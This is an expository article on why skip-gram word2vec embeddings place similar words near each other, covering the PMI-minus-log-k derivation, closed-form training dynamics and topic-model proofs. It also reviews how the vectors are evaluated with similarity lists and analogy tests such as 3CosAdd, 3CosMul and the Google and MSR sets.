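If the output vectors are held fixed, learning the input vectors is logistic regression, which predicts a yes or no from a list of numbers. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that it splits into a separate regression for each centre word. Each real pair containing the word is a "yes", each false pair is a "no", and the predictions are made from the output vectors. The regression's weights are the word's input vector, and no other word's input vector is used.

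Write p(c | w) for the share of word w's real pairs that have c as the context word, and q(c) for the probability of drawing c as a negative. Each real pair comes with k negatives, so the average objective for w, per real pair, is

Σ [p(c | w) ln σ(u · v) + k q(c) ln σ(−u · v)]

where v is the input vector of w, u is the output vector of c, and the sum runs over all context words c. The frozen output vectors are the same for every centre word, and so are k and q(c). Only p(c | w) differs from word to word. If *oculist* and *eye-doctor* have exactly the same context distribution, their regressions are identical, and the best vector for one is also the best for the other. This holds even if one word is a thousand times as common, because the formula contains shares and not counts.

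Two identical regressions could still have different solutions if each had several equally good ones. The curvature of the objective rules this out. In any direction z, the second derivative is

−Σ [p(c | w) + k q(c)] σ(u · v) σ(−u · v) (u · z)²

Every term in the sum is positive unless u is at a right angle to z. If the output vectors span the space, meaning that no direction is at a right angle to all of them, the objective curves downwards everywhere and has at most one peak. With hundreds of thousands of output vectors and only 300 dimensions, this condition is easy to meet.

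The full softmax version behaves in the same way. Zhang and colleagues add up the updates to a word's input vector over the whole corpus and get

change in v = η × 2C × p(w) × Σ [p(c | w) − p̂(c | w)] u

where C is the window size, p(w) is the word's frequency and p̂ is the model's predicted probability. A frequent word's vector moves faster, but the direction depends only on the gap between the actual and predicted context distributions. They tested this on a 36-word text. After 500 passes, the model gave *star* a probability of 0.172 of appearing near *every*, against 0.167 in the text by their count, and gave words that never appeared near it at most 0.014.

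The match was much weaker on a larger sample of Wikipedia. For 18 centre words, the correlation between actual and predicted probabilities across 10,000 context words was only 0.27 to 0.40. Zhang and colleagues count this as support. But they trained that model with negative sampling, which doesn't fit the softmax probabilities, so based on Dyer's analysis, we would expect a weak correlation.

In real training the output vectors change too, but the argument still holds. At a joint optimum of the two tables, the input vectors must be the best ones for those output vectors, since otherwise changing the input vectors alone would improve the objective. Two words with identical context distributions therefore have identical input vectors at any such optimum.

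Real words never have identical context distributions. A small difference moves the objective's peak only a little in directions where the objective curves steeply, but can move it far in directions where the output vectors have only small components. The argument also doesn't cover vectors that are still changing when training stops, which matters most for rare words because they get few updates.

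### "Occurs with" and "is used like"

The dot product of the input vector of *coffee* and the output vector of *cup* measures how strongly the two words occur together. Comparing the input vectors of *coffee* and *tea* measures whether the two words have similar contexts, and the result can be high even if they never appear in the same sentence. The objective directly trains only the dot products between input and output vectors, so the similarity between input vectors, which most users of word vectors want, is a by-product.

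Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016), in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, showed the difference with vectors from 619 million queries to the search engine Bing. They list the nearest neighbours of three words by cosine, first among the input vectors and then among the output vectors:

| Word | Nearest input vectors | Nearest output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| yale | harvard, nyu, cornell, tulane, tufts | faculty, alumni, orientation, haven, graduate |
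| seahawks | 49ers, broncos, packers, nfl, steelers | highlights, jerseys, tshirts, seattle, hats |
| eminem | rihanna, ludacris, kanye, beyonce, 2pac | rap, featuring, tracklist, diss, performs |

The input vectors closest to *yale* belong to other universities, which people search for in the same ways. The closest output vectors belong to words that people type alongside *yale*. Mitra and colleagues used CBOW, but they expect the method to work equally well with skip-gram. They offer their three example words, including *yale*, as anecdotal evidence.

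### Angles that the objective leaves open

Levy and Goldberg wrote in 2014 that they knew of no formal proof that training maximises the dot product of similar words. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) shows that the objective alone can't provide one. If we multiply every input vector by an invertible matrix and every output vector by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, every input-output dot product stays the same, and so does the objective. But the matrix may stretch, squash or shear the space, so the angles between input vectors can change almost arbitrarily.

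Their example has three words with input vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). One suitable matrix turns them into (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375), which raises the cosine between the first two words from 0 to 0.99. Both sets of vectors do equally well on the objective, although the first two words look unrelated in one set and nearly synonymous in the other.

Two words with equal input vectors still have equal input vectors after any such change, so the argument from separate regressions still holds. But that argument shows only that words with identical contexts get identical vectors. How close the vectors of words with similar contexts end up also depends on things outside the objective, such as the small random starting values and how gradient steps move the vectors away from them.

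Mu and colleagues propose penalizing the squared lengths of all the vectors. They prove that, if both tables have full rank, the only freedom left is to rotate or reflect the whole space, which changes no length or angle. Yrjänäinen and colleagues remove that freedom too, by fixing the output vectors of as many words as there are dimensions. The standard software uses neither method.

### The optimal score is PMI minus log k

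The separate regressions show that a word's vector depends on its contexts, but they don't give the scores. Levy and Goldberg worked out the scores for negative sampling, starting by collecting all the terms in the objective that involve a given pair of words.

Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs that contain w as the centre word and c as the context word, and |D| the total number of pairs. The program draws k negatives for each of the #(w) real pairs, and a fraction #(c) / |D| of those draws are c. On average, it therefore makes k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| false copies of the pair. If x is the pair's score, its part of the objective is

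#(w, c) ln σ(x) + k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| × ln σ(−x)

The next step is to assume that the program can set x for this pair without affecting the score of any other pair. The best x is then where the slope is zero:

#(w, c) × (1 − σ(x)) = k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| × σ(x)

The left side is the upward pull of the real copies and the right side is the downward pull of the false ones. Since (1 − σ(x)) / σ(x) equals e^−x, rearranging gives

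e^x = #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) × 1/k

Taking logarithms gives the result:

x = PMI(w, c) − ln k

In the invented corpus of a million pairs, *coffee* is the centre word in 1,000, *cup* is the context word in 2,000, and they occur together in 100. With k = 5, the program makes on average 5 × 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 false copies of the pair. The model does best by giving it a probability of 100 / 110 = 0.91 of being real, which takes a score of

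ln 50 − ln 5 = 3.91 − 1.61 = ln 10 = 2.30

A pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0. With five negatives, its best score is therefore −1.61, and its probability of being real is one in six. A pair has to occur more than five times as often as chance predicts to get a positive score. Subtracting ln k lowers every PMI value by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

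The derivation assumes negatives are drawn in proportion to word frequency, while word2vec raises the frequencies to the power 3/4. Levy and Goldberg note that this only replaces the context word's probability in the PMI formula with the adjusted one. Subsampling and random window sizes similarly change the counts.

The formula also shows what happens to words with similar but unequal contexts. Take just two context words, *cup* and *road*, with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally frequent overall, and one negative sample per real pair. Each number in an input vector is the score for one context word, so it settles at the logarithm of that context word's share of the input word's contexts divided by its overall frequency, 0.5. If *coffee* has 80% of its contexts with *cup* and 20% with *road*, its vector is (ln 1.6, ln 0.4) = (0.47, −0.92). With shares of 75% and 25%, *cocoa* gets (0.41,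 −0.69), and with 10% and 90%, *car* gets (−1.61, 0.59). The cosine between *coffee* and *cocoa* is 0.998, and between *coffee* and *car* it is −0.73. These cosines depend on the output vectors being at right angles. If they weren't, the input vectors would have different angles between them but give the same scores.

### The condition: enough dimensions

The assumption that each score can move independently fails in practice. In Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia experiment, the table of scores has about 36 billion cells. With 300 numbers per vector, the input and output vectors contain only 114 million numbers in total, so most of the scores can't be set freely. Reproducing an arbitrary table exactly could take as many dimensions as there are words.

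Another obstacle is that some word-context pairs never occur in the corpus. Such a pair appears only as a negative sample, so its best score is minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reach. Training therefore moves the scores towards PMI minus ln k but cannot match it for every pair.

To see how close training gets, Levy and Goldberg estimated the objective for their trained models and compared it with its value when every score is optimal. They sampled 10 million real pairs and drew one random false pair for each. The table gives the percentage by which each trained model missed the optimal value:

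| Negatives per real pair | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | 29.4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 39.3% | 36.0% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 7.8% | 6.4% | 6.0% |

Models with more dimensions came closer to the optimum, as the derivation predicts, but even the largest missed it by 6% or 7%. Levy and Goldberg don't explain why, at 500 dimensions, the models trained with one or five negative samples had such large errors when the model trained with fifteen did not.

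These percentages are probably only a rough guide. In the same experiment, shifted PPMI, a table that replaces every negative target with 0, came within 0.0001% of the optimum, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. With k = 5, if a pair occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, a score of 0 instead of −1.61 makes its part of the objective 54% worse, and such pairs are common.

### Errors on frequent pairs cost more

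When the scores can't all be right, training gives priority to frequent pairs, because a pair's part of the objective grows with its number of real and false copies. Levy and Goldberg call this a weighted matrix factorisation. Factorisation means finding two tables, here the input and output vectors, whose product approximates a larger one.

The invented corpus shows how uneven the weighting is. Lowering the score of *coffee* and *cup* by 2, from its optimum of 2.30 to 0.30, reduces the objective by about 30 units. Two words that each occur only once, and occur together, have a PMI of 13.8 and a best score of 12.2 with five negatives. Lowering that score by 2 reduces the objective by only about 0.00002 units, because the model still gives the pair a probability of almost 1 of being real. PMI overrates rare pairs, but this does little damage in skip-gram because reproducing those values barely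 improves the objective. Singular value decomposition of a PMI table, however, gives an error of 2 the same weight in either cell.

*word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA* (Landgraf and Bellay, 2017) identifies the model as a form of principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises a table by its few strongest patterns. The logistic version is for tables of yes-or-no outcomes, such as real and false pairs, and the weights here come from the number of copies of each pair. This places skip-gram in a known family of methods but doesn't provide a formula for the solution, and no efficient general method for finding the best weighted factorisation is known.

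### Which approximation training finds

Levy and Goldberg's theorem gives the target, but many different sets of short vectors approximate that target, and the theorem doesn't identify which set training finds. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) identified that set for a model with a slightly simplified objective. They solved the simplified problem exactly, with the limit on dimensions in place from the start, rather than compressing the exact optimum afterwards.

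Near a score of 0, the loss on a real pair, −ln σ(x), is close to a parabola. Apart from a constant and an overall factor of one half, it is x²/4 − x, and the loss on a false pair is x²/4 + x. If a pair has a real copies and b false ones, its total loss is (a + b) x²/4 − (a − b) x, which is smallest at

x = (a − b) / [½ (a + b)]

Karkada and colleagues call the table of these values M*. Each cell is the actual count minus the chance count, divided by their average. With one negative per real pair, *coffee* and *cup* have an actual count of a = 100 and a chance count of b = 2, so their value is 98 / 51 = 1.92.

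For pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts, M* is almost the same as PMI. At the extremes it is very different:

| Actual count divided by chance count | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the pair never occurs) | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 3.91 | 1.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.00 |

M* never goes below −2 or above 2, so neither empty cells nor freak coincidences between rare words can dominate it.

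Their second simplification is to weight each pair so that its real and false copies add up to the same total for every pair, which makes errors in all cells count equally. They argue that word2vec's subsampling and adjusted negative sampling have a similar effect, because both reduce the influence of very frequent words. The third simplification is to use one vector per word as both its input and output vector.

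With these changes, the loss equals the sum of squared differences between M* and the table of dot products, up to a constant and an overall factor. With 200 dimensions, the vectors that minimize this loss encode the 200 strongest patterns in M*. These patterns are eigenvectors of M*, and the strength of each is its eigenvalue. A word's coordinate for each pattern is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. This solution is unique except for rotations and reflections, which don't change the angles between word vectors, so those angles depend only on the co-occurrence counts and the training settings.

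### One pattern at a time

The simplified model also allowed Karkada and colleagues to work out how the vectors develop. They assume that training takes tiny steps on the whole corpus at once and that the vectors start very small. Let λ be the strength of a pattern and s² its current size in the vectors. Then the size grows at the rate

s² × (λ − s²)

At first s² is tiny, so the pattern grows exponentially, and faster if λ is larger. Growth levels off as s² approaches λ, and the whole curve is S-shaped. The time a pattern takes to appear is about

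(1/λ) × ln(λ / s²)

where s² now stands for its starting size. Suppose three patterns have strengths of 100, 50 and 10 and all start at 0.01. They appear after about 0.09, 0.17 and 0.69 units of training time. The strongest is essentially complete before the weakest is visible.

The model therefore learns its patterns one at a time, strongest first, until it runs out of dimensions. Stopping training early has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions, because both leave out the weaker patterns. The proof is complete only for vectors that start out aligned with the patterns. For random starting values, Karkada and colleagues argue that the vectors align quickly while they are still tiny. Their derivation drops some small terms, and they leave a rigorous version to later work.

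### How closely the simplified model matches word2vec

To check their simplifications, Karkada and colleagues trained both models on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, with vectors of 200 numbers and a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words. The word2vec model kept the usual subsampling, random window sizes and adjusted negative sampling, with one negative per real pair. They also factorised M*, PPMI and PMI directly, with no training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the Google analogy questions, and the correlation with human ratings on two lists of word pairs, MEN and WordSim353:

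| Method | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Direct factorisation of PPMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The simplified model came within three points of word2vec on analogies and within 0.02 on both lists of ratings. Building and factorising M* took about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The two factorisations scored 66.3% and 8.4%, so the choice of target matters a great deal when dimensions are few. PMI falls towards minus infinity for pairs that rarely occur together, so a method that minimises squared error uses up its 200 patterns fitting those cells. PPMI avoids that problem and almost matched word2vec on the ratings, but not on the analogies.

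Similar scores don't prove that two models have learned the same thing, so Karkada and colleagues also compared the patterns themselves by listing the words closest to each one. In both trained models, the strongest pattern picked out personal names (*jones*, *scott*, *frank*), the second was about government (*government*, *council*, *republic*), and the third was about geography (*adjacent*, *located*, *bay*), all common topics on Wikipedia. With PPMI, the first two patterns were both names. By the hundredth pattern, no model's list had an obvious theme.

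In a separate experiment on 41 million words of other text, they applied the simplifications one at a time. Replacing the loss with its parabola barely changed the course of training, but the special weighting separated the patterns cleanly, while in ordinary word2vec they mixed a little as they grew. So the simplified model learns the patterns strictly one by one, and word2vec does so only approximately.

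Using one vector per word is a bigger departure from word2vec. It makes a pair's score equal to the similarity of its two words, so this model can't reproduce the difference between how *yale* relates to *faculty* and how it relates to *harvard*. It also can't represent patterns with negative strength, though with only 200 dimensions the positive ones are enough to fill the vectors. The vocabulary was also small and covered only 53% of the analogy questions. Karkada and colleagues can't characterise the solution for arbitrary weights, and their theorem doesn't cover word2vec's actual negative sampling, because it treats centre and context words differently. The case for applying their result to word2vec rests on the close match in their experiments.

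Two later papers build on this result. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) considers words whose co-occurrence depends only on how far apart they are on a continuous scale, as the names of years might. The vectors for such words lie along a curve. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) considers words arranged in a tree of categories, where co-occurrence falls with distance on the tree, and reports that extra dimensions add progressively finer patterns. Karkada and colleagues themselves use the patterns to analyse the offsets behind analogies.

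### From similar topics to nearby vectors

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) directly proves, under strong assumptions about the text, that similar words get nearby vectors under the skip-gram objective, which none of the results above do. It assumes the text comes from a topic model, a standard statistical model in which each document is a mixture of topics and each topic is a list of word probabilities. A document about farming might be 70% vegetables and 30% weather. The model ignores word order, so the whole document serves as the context window.

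In such a text, a word's loadings are its probabilities under each topic. Dividing them by the word's overall frequency gives its topic profile. Two words with proportional loadings, such as a common and a rare word that both appear only in the vegetable topic, have the same profile. Freyaldenhoven's theorem assumes that the vectors reach the target of PMI minus ln k exactly and that every pair of words has some chance of co-occurring. Under these assumptions, the distance between two words' input vectors lies between two fixed multiples of the distance between their profiles, so words with the same profile get identical vectors.

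The proof subtracts one row of the target table from another. This cancels ln k, which is the same in every entry, and leaves the difference between the two words' PMI values for each context word. PMI is the logarithm of a ratio. As long as the ratios stay between two fixed positive bounds, a small difference in ratios means a small difference in logarithms, and vice versa. The topic model then relates the ratios to the profiles.

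The two multiples can be far apart, and the gap grows with the largest ratio divided by the smallest. If one pair occurs 50 times as often as chance predicts and another occurs a tenth as often as chance predicts, that factor alone is 500. The gap also grows when the output vectors extend much further in some directions than in others, so the freedom that Mu and colleagues found affects the bound. For real text, where ratios vary widely, the theorem allows a lot of distortion.

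It also concerns the target table, not the trained vectors, as Freyaldenhoven stresses. Trained vectors approximate the target well only if a few patterns capture most of it. In simulated topic models with 2 to 50 topics and 100 to 2,500 words, the strongest patterns, numbering one fewer than the topics, carried 90.5% to 99.5% of the total strength. In a small simulation with 16 fruits and vegetables, skip-gram trained on 363 documents of 487 words separated the fruits from the vegetables. Its map of the words looked nearly the same as one that Freyaldenhoven computed directly from the co-occurrence ratios, apart from rotation and scale. The approximation got worse in simulations where each document focused more on a single topic.

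## How word vectors are tested, and what the first tests found

The proofs describe the vectors that skip-gram would produce if the text met certain assumptions and training reached its optimum. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, so researchers also test trained vectors directly, mostly in two ways. A similarity test checks whether ranking pairs of words by cosine gives the same order as people's rankings. An analogy test checks whether adding and subtracting vectors identifies the missing word in an analogy.

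### Similarity tests

The best-known similarity test is WordSim-353, a list of 353 pairs of English words with human ratings. People with near-native English scored each pair from 0 (totally unrelated) to 10 (very much related or identical), and a pair's rating is the mean of its scores. Thirteen people scored 153 of the pairs, and 16 scored the other 200 (Gabrilovich, 2002, *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*).

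Cosines run from −1 to 1 and the ratings from 0 to 10, so testers ignore the values and compare only the order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each value with its rank, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each pair, and combines the differences:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n (n² − 1)]

where n is the number of pairs. A ρ of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The ratings below come from Hugging Face's *WordSim353*, an online copy of the list, and the cosines are invented:

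| Pair | Human rating | Cosine | Human rank | Cosine rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dollar, buck | 8.56 | 0.38 | 1 | 3 |
| dollar, yen | 6.31 | 0.62 | 2 | 1 |
| drink, eat | 4.13 | 0.45 | 3 | 2 |
| dollar, loss | 2.19 | 0.30 | 4 | 4 |
| drink, car | 0.31 | 0.12 | 5 | 5 |

The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The low cosine for *dollar* and *buck* is invented but plausible, because skip-gram gives *buck* a single vector for both of its meanings, a dollar and a male deer.

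MEN is a larger list of 3,000 word pairs. Its makers thought people found it more natural to compare pairs than to give absolute scores, so they showed each rater two pairs at a time and asked which was more related. Each pair was compared with 50 others, and its score is the number of times raters chose it. Two of the makers also rated every pair on a seven-point scale. Their ratings correlated at only 0.68 with each other, but the average of the two correlated at 0.84 with the MEN scores. The makers suggested 0.84 as an upper limit on what a model could realistically achieve.

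*One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) lists word2vec at 0.70 on WordSim-353 and 0.74 on MEN, and Karkada and colleagues got about the same scores in their 2025 rerun. Ranjan also tested newer models built to turn whole sentences into vectors. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.811 on WordSim-353 and 0.855 on MEN, slightly above the supposed limit. A model can agree with the crowd better than those two people did because a score from 50 comparisons is less noisy than two people's ratings.

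Given the bare words, the newer model scored 0.723 and 0.784, only a little better than word2vec. The higher scores came from putting "Represent the semantic concept:" in front of each word. Ranjan tried eight ways of presenting the words and reported the best one for each list, which inflates the results somewhat because the same lists were used to choose the format and to score it. Another model, voyage-3, went from −0.08 on WordSim-353 with bare words to 0.715 with a prompt.

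Small differences on WordSim-353 mean little, because with only 353 pairs a correlation near 0.7 is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. On MEN, which has more pairs, the uncertainty is under 0.02.

A high score means that cosines follow people's general sense of how related two words are. The raters of both lists judged relatedness, which is broader than similarity. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory points out that *clothes* and *closet* are rated 8.00 in WordSim-353 but only 1.96 in SimLex-999, a later list that rates similarity alone. A single number per pair also doesn't show how the words are related. *Brother* and *sister* are closely related, and so are *walk* and *walked*, but in a different way.

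### Analogy questions and 3CosAdd

An analogy question gives three words and leaves out the fourth, as in "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to which word?" In symbols, a is to a* as b is to x. The solver has to infer the relation from the first pair and apply it to the third word.

The standard scoring rule computes b − a + a* and searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named it 3CosAdd:

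answer = the word x, other than a, a* and b, with the largest cos(x, b − a + a*)

An answer is correct only if it is exactly the expected word, so a synonym counts as wrong. With Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, a random guess would be right about once in 190,000 questions.

The size of the vocabulary affects the score, because every extra word is another possible wrong answer. Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski searched 300,000 words in *Don't count, predict!* (2014), and they point out that Mikolov and colleagues searched a million in one of their 2013 papers and about 700,000 in the other. So scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, even on the same questions.

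Levy and Goldberg showed that 3CosAdd has a simpler form when every vector has length 1, as in the original experiments. By definition,

cos(x, b − a + a*) = x · (b − a + a*) / |b − a + a*|

The length in the denominator is the same for every candidate x, so it can't change which candidate wins. The dot product splits into three, and between vectors of length 1 a dot product is a cosine. The rule therefore picks the word with the largest

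cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

The answer should be similar to b and a* (*king* and *woman* in the example) and unlike a (*man*). This form combines three ordinary similarities instead of using an offset. Levy and Goldberg find it "much less puzzling" than the arithmetic, although the two are mathematically equivalent.

The same form shows why the rule excludes the three question words as answers. If *king* were allowed, its first term would be cos(king, king) = 1, the highest possible value. When *king* is about as similar to *man* as to *woman*, the other two terms nearly cancel, so its total would be close to 1, which few other words could beat. Later checks found that analogy scores depend heavily on this exclusion.

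### Why Mosul beats Iraq

3CosAdd adds three similarities, so one large term can outweigh the others. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to which word?" The right answer is *Iraq*, but 3CosAdd gives *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city.

Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with 600 numbers per vector, and also used the rows of a PPMI matrix as vectors. Both sets of vectors led to the same mistake. The table gives each candidate's cosine with the three question words, and its scores under 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, the rule they proposed instead. The scores are calculated from the rounded cosines.

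| Vectors | Candidate | Baghdad | London | England | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | Mosul | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| PPMI | Iraq | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Skip-gram | Mosul | 0.755 | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.744 | 0.691 |
| Skip-gram | Iraq | 0.631 | 0.130 | 0.153 | 0.654 | 0.737 |

*Iraq* is closer to *England* than *Mosul* is because *Iraq* and *England* are both countries, and the question depends on this. But with the skip-gram vectors this gives *Iraq* an advantage of only 0.023, and its lower similarity to *London* adds another 0.011. *Mosul* is closer to *Baghdad* by 0.124, so it gets the higher total score.

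3CosMul multiplies and divides where 3CosAdd adds and subtracts:

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / [cos(x, a) + 0.001]

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The score now depends on proportional differences in similarity. With the PPMI vectors, *Iraq* is 58% more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, while *Mosul* is only 18% more similar to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is. *Iraq* therefore gets the higher score, even though being closer to *London* lowers its score somewhat.

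The repair is less convincing for skip-gram. Cosines between trained vectors can be negative, which would make the products meaningless, so Levy and Goldberg say they first convert each cosine c to (c + 1)/2. But the skip-gram scores they print for this question use the unconverted cosines. After conversion, *Mosul* scores 0.868 and *Iraq* 0.831, so the wrong answer ranks first again. The conversion moves small cosines close to one half, which shrinks the 18% difference between 0.153 and 0.130 to a 2% difference between 0.577 and 0.565.

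The new rule raised the accuracy of the skip-gram vectors on both standard question sets, from 54.0% to 59.1% on MSR and from 62.7% to 66.7% on Google.

### The MSR and Google question sets

Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig published the MSR set in 2013, the same year as skip-gram. Its 8,000 questions all test grammatical forms of adjectives (*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*), nouns (*dog* is to *dog's* as *cat* is to *cat's*) and verbs (*work* is to *worked* as *accept* is to *accepted*). They took their vectors from a recurrent network, a language model that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. They found that apples − apple was close to cars − car, although they hadn't trained the network to produce this pattern.

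Mikolov and colleagues made a broader test for skip-gram, the Google set, with 8,869 semantic questions of five types and 10,675 syntactic questions of nine types. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and joined pairs from the same list to make questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states became about 2,500 questions. The set leaves out multi-word names, such as *New York*. The researchers thought a perfect score was unlikely, because synonyms count as mistakes and the models have no information about word structure.

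This construction makes the set look larger than it is. City-state pairs make up more than a quarter of the semantic questions, and each of the 68 pairs appears in about 74 questions. One badly placed vector can therefore cause dozens of wrong answers, and the semantic score gives a lot of weight to geography. Mikolov and colleagues also used questions from the set to choose their settings and to report their results.

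Their most controlled comparison trained four models on the same 320 million words, with 640 numbers per vector. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Google, semantic | Google, syntactic | MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

Skip-gram correctly answered more than twice as many semantic questions as any other model tested, and CBOW scored highest on the grammar questions. Mikolov and colleagues had removed the non-linear layer from both models for speed and expected to lose some precision, but on this test both did at least as well as the networks that kept it.

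The comparison used the same text and vector length for every model, but not the same window. Skip-gram used up to ten words on each side and CBOW used four, while the two networks used only earlier words. Distant words carry a lot of information about topic and little about grammar, so skip-gram's wider window could explain some of its lead on semantic questions. Mikolov and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the window from that of the model.

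The totals also hide large differences between relations. Levy and Goldberg broke down their skip-gram results on the Google set, using 3CosMul:

| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | Athens, Greece | 90.5% |
| Nationality adjectives | Switzerland, Swiss | 89.4% |
| Comparatives | great, greater | 86.1% |
| Capitals of the world | Astana, Kazakhstan | 77.6% |
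| Male and female | brother, sister | 76.5% |
| Plural nouns | mouse, mice | 72.2% |
| Past tense | walking, walked | 65.8% |
| Cities and states | Chicago, Illinois | 57.0% |
| Opposites | possibly, impossibly | 37.1% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | apparent, apparently | 24.3% |
| Currencies | Angola, kwanza | 14.6% |

An overall score of 67% is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular relation. The famous example of *king* and *queen* belongs to one of the easier groups.

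Analogy scores are also a poor guide to how well a model predicts text. Mikolov and colleagues tested skip-gram on 1,040 sentences from Microsoft, each with a missing word and five candidates to fill the gap. They had the model predict the surrounding words from each candidate and chose the candidate with the best total score. This got 48.0% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Latent semantic analysis got 49%, and recurrent networks, which had done worst on the analogies, got 55.4%. A weighted mix of skip-gram and recurrent networks reached 58.9%, the best result at the time, so the two models must have made partly different mistakes.

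### More text and longer vectors

Mikolov and colleagues measured the effect of size with CBOW, using only the questions whose words were among the 30,000 most frequent. The columns give the number of training words, and the entries are percentages of correct answers:

| Numbers per vector | 24 million | 98 million | 391 million | 783 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
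| 100 | 19.4 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| 300 | 23.2 | 35.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| 600 | 24.0 | 36.5 | 46.6 | 50.4 |

Lengthening the vectors or adding training text soon brings little improvement on its own. With 24 million words of text, doubling the vectors from 300 to 600 numbers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. Doubling the text from 391 to 783 million words also added less than a point with 50 numbers per vector, but nearly four points with 600. Mikolov and colleagues concluded that vector length and the amount of text have to increase together, and noted that it was then common to train on a lot of text with vectors that were too short.

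On the full set of questions, skip-gram was more accurate with more text or longer vectors. Training with one pass through 783 million words and 300 numbers per vector took a day, and the vectors answered 49.2% of the questions correctly. Doubling the text raised accuracy to 53.8% and took two days. Doubling the vector length instead raised it to 55.5% and took two and a half days. The largest run, with 1,000 numbers per vector and 6 billion words, reached 65.6% overall, with 66.1% on semantic questions and 65.1% on syntactic ones. CBOW reached 63.7% with the same text and vector length. It trailed skip-gram by nine points on semantic questions, compared with 31 points in the smaller experiment.

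These scores were far above those of any published vectors that Mikolov and colleagues tested, but some of the gap came from differences in the amount of training text. The best of the older vectors, from a recurrent network trained on 320 million words, scored 24.6%. Vectors from Joseph Turian and colleagues, trained on 37 million words, scored about 2%.

Skip-gram also scores poorly when trained on very little text. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) reports scores of 1.2% to 1.6% on the Google set for skip-gram trained on the million-word Brown corpus. The models correctly answered 12% to 20% of the semantic questions, but only 306 of these used words that the models had vectors for. They correctly answered less than 1% of the 7,878 syntactic questions.

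Mikolov and colleagues built a third set of 3,218 questions for the phrases that their software joins into single tokens. It covers newspapers, ice hockey teams, basketball teams, airlines and company executives. A typical question is "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to which phrase?", and the answer is *Toronto Maple Leafs*. Their largest model, trained on 33 billion words, answered 72% of these questions correctly.

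Since then, training on more text has not consistently raised scores. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe, a method that fits vectors to co-occurrence counts, in *A New Pair of GloVes*. With 300 numbers per vector and 11.9 billion words of Wikipedia and news, the new vectors scored 71.8% on the Google set and 59.4% on MSR. With 220 billion words, mostly from the web, they scored 70.8% and 62.3%. The original 2014 vectors, trained on about 6 billion words, scored 71.7% and 61.4%.

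Later language models did not always beat the older vectors on analogy tests. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared eleven models on BATS, another set of analogies. Two large commercial models, OpenAI's ADA and Google's PaLM, beat the older methods, but word2vec often ranked above the open-source language models. Word2vec's accuracy ranged from 12% to 46%, depending on the scoring rule.

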